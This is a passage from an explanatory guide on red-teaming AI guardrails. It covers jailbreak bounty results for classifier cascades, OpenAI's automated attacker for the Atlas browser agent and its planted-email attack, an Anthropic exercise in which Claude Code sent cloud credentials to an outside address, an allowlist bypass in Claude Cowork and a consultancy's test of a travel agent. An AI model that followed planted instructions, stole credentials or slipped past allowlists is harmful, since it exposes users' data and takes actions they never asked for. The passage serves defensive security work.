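| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% | 27.8% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

The exchange classifier's vulnerability rate is less than half that of the separate classifiers, but the counts are small. If the two systems were equally vulnerable, the exchange classifier would have two or fewer of the 15 vulnerabilities about a quarter of the time. The tests also differed because the separate classifiers guarded an older Claude model, and the bounty rules and questions changed before the test of the cascade. Still, the time people needed suggests that the exchange classifier is harder to break. The only universal jailbreak against it took 100 hours, while four against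 the separate classifiers took 27 hours on average.

In the final system, the probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier, and the system then weights their scores nearly equally. Two detectors trained on the same texts often lack independence. The probe's scores agreed less closely with the classifier's than the scores of two ordinary classifiers agreed with each other, so a disguise that fools one is less likely to fool the other.

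In its summary of the work, Anthropic describes the 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the original system, using the 0.38% figure from 2025. The rate is about a third lower than that of the separate classifiers in the table, and the two intermediate systems refused even less.

Red-teamers in the bounty programme found no universal jailbreak for the two-stage cascade, but experts outside the programme did, using automated tools and substantial effort. A claim that nobody broke a system therefore means little without details of who tried and what tools they had.

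Some of the attacks also made the model's answers worse. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74% to 32% with one attack and to 49% with another. A red team should record this loss, since less accurate answers are less useful to an attacker. But the difference between the two attacks suggests that someone could find a third that does less damage, so a weakness is still worth fixing even if the attack that exposed it makes the answers worse.

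These scores don't predict how well any system would protect the email assistant, because the attacker in these tests is the user and the forbidden content belongs to a few known subjects. But the design lesson still applies. Separate checks may find nothing wrong with the supplier's email or with an outgoing message that has a price list attached. A check that examines both, along with the request for a summary, is much more likely to catch the attack.

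### Automated attackers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI uses an automated attacker to find injections that work on the browser agent in its Atlas browser. According to OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), the attacker is a language model trained by reinforcement learning. It can send a draft injection to a simulator, which runs the browser agent on the draft and returns the agent's full reasoning and actions. The attacker then revises the draft and can repeat the process several times before settling on a final version.

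One attack it found was an email planted in a user's inbox. When the user asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. OpenAI writes that its attacker can steer the agent through harmful tasks of tens or hundreds of steps, and that it found strategies that had not appeared in the company's human red teaming or in outside reports.

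OpenAI responded to the discovery of a new class of attacks by training a new version of the agent's model against them and releasing it to all Atlas users. It also uses the recorded attacks to improve monitoring, the safety instructions in the model's context and other safeguards. This is sensible because a trace may show that other parts of the system, besides the model, could have stopped the attack. OpenAI also plans to copy techniques it observes in real attacks and feed them into the same process.

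OpenAI's attacker has an advantage over outsiders because it can read reasoning that the company hides from users. That should help OpenAI find weaknesses before criminals do. But OpenAI doesn't report a false-alarm rate or attack success rates from before and after the update, so outsiders can't tell how much safer the agent became. Using one attacker for both training and testing is also risky, because the agent may learn that attacker's usual methods. Human red-teamers or a separately trained attacker would give a fairer test.

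Google DeepMind describes a similar programme in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025). It continuously runs a suite of adaptive attacks against past, current and future versions of Gemini. Testing several versions makes it easier to notice when a new model is less resistant to them than its predecessor.

### Findings that call for a control

In February 2026, a researcher on an internal red-team exercise at Anthropic tricked an employee into starting Claude Code with a malicious prompt. The prompt came ready to paste in an ordinary email asking for help. Along with routine instructions, it told Claude to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs.

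Anthropic describes this as a direct injection because the instructions came through the user. Its model-level defences check actions against the user's intent, and here the user had apparently asked for the theft. Anthropic concludes that a classifier had nothing unusual to catch, and that only limits on the agent's environment would have stopped the theft. The agent shouldn't be able to read the credentials file, and the network should block data sent to unapproved addresses.

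This may be slightly too strong, because a check on actions could treat sending credentials to an unknown address as suspicious, whoever asked for it, and might stop some of the runs. But the check would have to override what looks like the user's own instruction, and it could fail in the next run, whereas preventing the agent from opening the file keeps it safe in every run.

The 25 runs repeated a single prompt that had fooled a single employee. The prompt worked very reliably once someone had pasted it, but the runs don't measure how often employees would fall for such an email or how often Claude would obey other prompts. Anthropic doesn't name the Claude model used.

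Deterministic controls can need repair too. Claude Cowork had a list of permitted addresses, but a planted document still got a user's files out through Anthropic's own service, which was on the list. The document supplied the attacker's access key, so the files went to the attacker's account, and the control missed this because it checked only the destination. Anthropic fixed the problem with a program that intercepts traffic to its service and rejects any request without the session's own key. It now treats each address on such a list as permission to use everything the address offers, which in this case included uploading files to any account.

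Other findings reveal steps that happen in the wrong order. Outside researchers reported three flaws in which Claude Code processed a project's settings, and could run code from them, before asking whether the developer trusted the folder. Anthropic changed the program to wait for the answer before it reads the settings. A better detector or a clearer question wouldn't have fixed the problem.

### A consultancy's test of a travel agent

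Smaller organisations often hire an outside company for red teaming. *Securing AI agents* (2026), a white paper from the consultancy Milliman, describes one such test on a demonstration agent that books holidays in Cornwall. The agent's main guardrail checked whether the user's message was about travel. DeepKeep, a security company, attacked the agent through its public interface without seeing the code and reported nine findings. Several involved forbidden requests that passed the guardrail because they were presented as travel questions.

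Milliman then tested DeepKeep's own firewall on user messages. It blocked 94% of attacks and 4% of legitimate requests, so both error rates were within the agreed limit of 10%. Milliman doesn't say how many messages it tested or whether DeepKeep had already found the attacks. DeepKeep had an interest in both results, since it searched for the weaknesses and supplied the firewall. Even if the 4% figure is accurate, the firewall would block at least one request in about a third of harmless ten-message conversations, assuming errors are independent.

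The firewall also checked user messages, which was the wrong place to catch some of the attacks. In one of Milliman's examples, a hotel owner adds a false safety notice to the hotel's database entry. A later user asks which hotels have rooms, and the agent replies that the competitors have lost their licences. The user's question is harmless, so checking it would not reveal the attack. Milliman acknowledges this and recommends further checks on tool calls and answers.

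Several of the other findings have simpler fixes. DeepKeep persuaded the booking agent to add a column to the hotel database. Giving the agent an account without permission to change the database's structure would have prevented this. A broad question about every hotel made the agent call an outside service until it reached the service's limit, which a cap on calls per request would prevent. The agent also confirmed a free night that nobody had authorised. The booking software should decide on discounts, regardless of the model's output.

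### Reporting the results

A red-team report should let someone who wasn't there judge how much protection the guardrails add and what drawbacks they have. For the email assistant, the main results might look like this, again with invented numbers. The red team tried 40 scenarios with 50 attempts each, then repeated the search with the guardrails on so that the attacks could adapt to them.

| | Guardrails off | Guardrails on |
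|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts (of 2,000) | 160 (8%) | 12 (0.6%) |
| Scenarios with at least one success (of 40) | 22 (55%) | 5 (12.5%) |
| Ordinary tasks completed (of 1,000) | 940 (94%) | 925 (92.5%) |
| Harmless messages flagged (of 10,000) | – | 25 (0.25%) |

The second row shows that a persistent attacker succeeds in one scenario in eight, though the first row alone would make the assistant look almost safe. Published results can differ just as much with the number of attempts. Anthropic writes that attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 in a Gray Swan benchmark succeeded about 0.1% of the time with one attempt, and 5% to 6% of the time after 100 adaptive attempts. A report should also name the five scenarios where attacks succeeded, since the fix may depend on what they have in common.

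False-alarm rates need to be measured at the same settings as attack results. Otherwise a developer could measure security with a strict threshold and convenience with a loose one. Anthropic reports both kinds of error for auto mode in Claude Code, which blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands and misses about 17% of "overeager" actions, in which the agent goes beyond what the user wanted. Its November 2025 browser comparison includes the number of attempts behind each attack rate (about 2,200 to 3,200) but no false-alarm rate.

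The report should state what the testers knew and could observe. DeepKeep had only the travel agent's public interface, while OpenAI's automated attacker could read the browser agent's reasoning. Participants in Sharma and colleagues' programme knew the system's design and could resubmit after learning which answers had counted as successes. These differences affect how quickly a tester finds a weakness, so the report should also give the hours spent, the number of attempts, any prize money, and whether the testers developed their attacks against this version of the system or reused them from another.

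The definition of success matters too, because testers may try to beat the scoring instead of the guardrail. In Sharma and colleagues' programme, a language model graded answers against a list of expected details. Many of the best reports relied on getting very long answers, or on rewording a question until it was nearly harmless. The email assistant's red team can avoid much of this by using a test mailbox as the outside address and counting a theft only when the price list arrives there. Attacks that change the summary need a different test, such as comparing the account number in the summary with the one on the genuine invoice.
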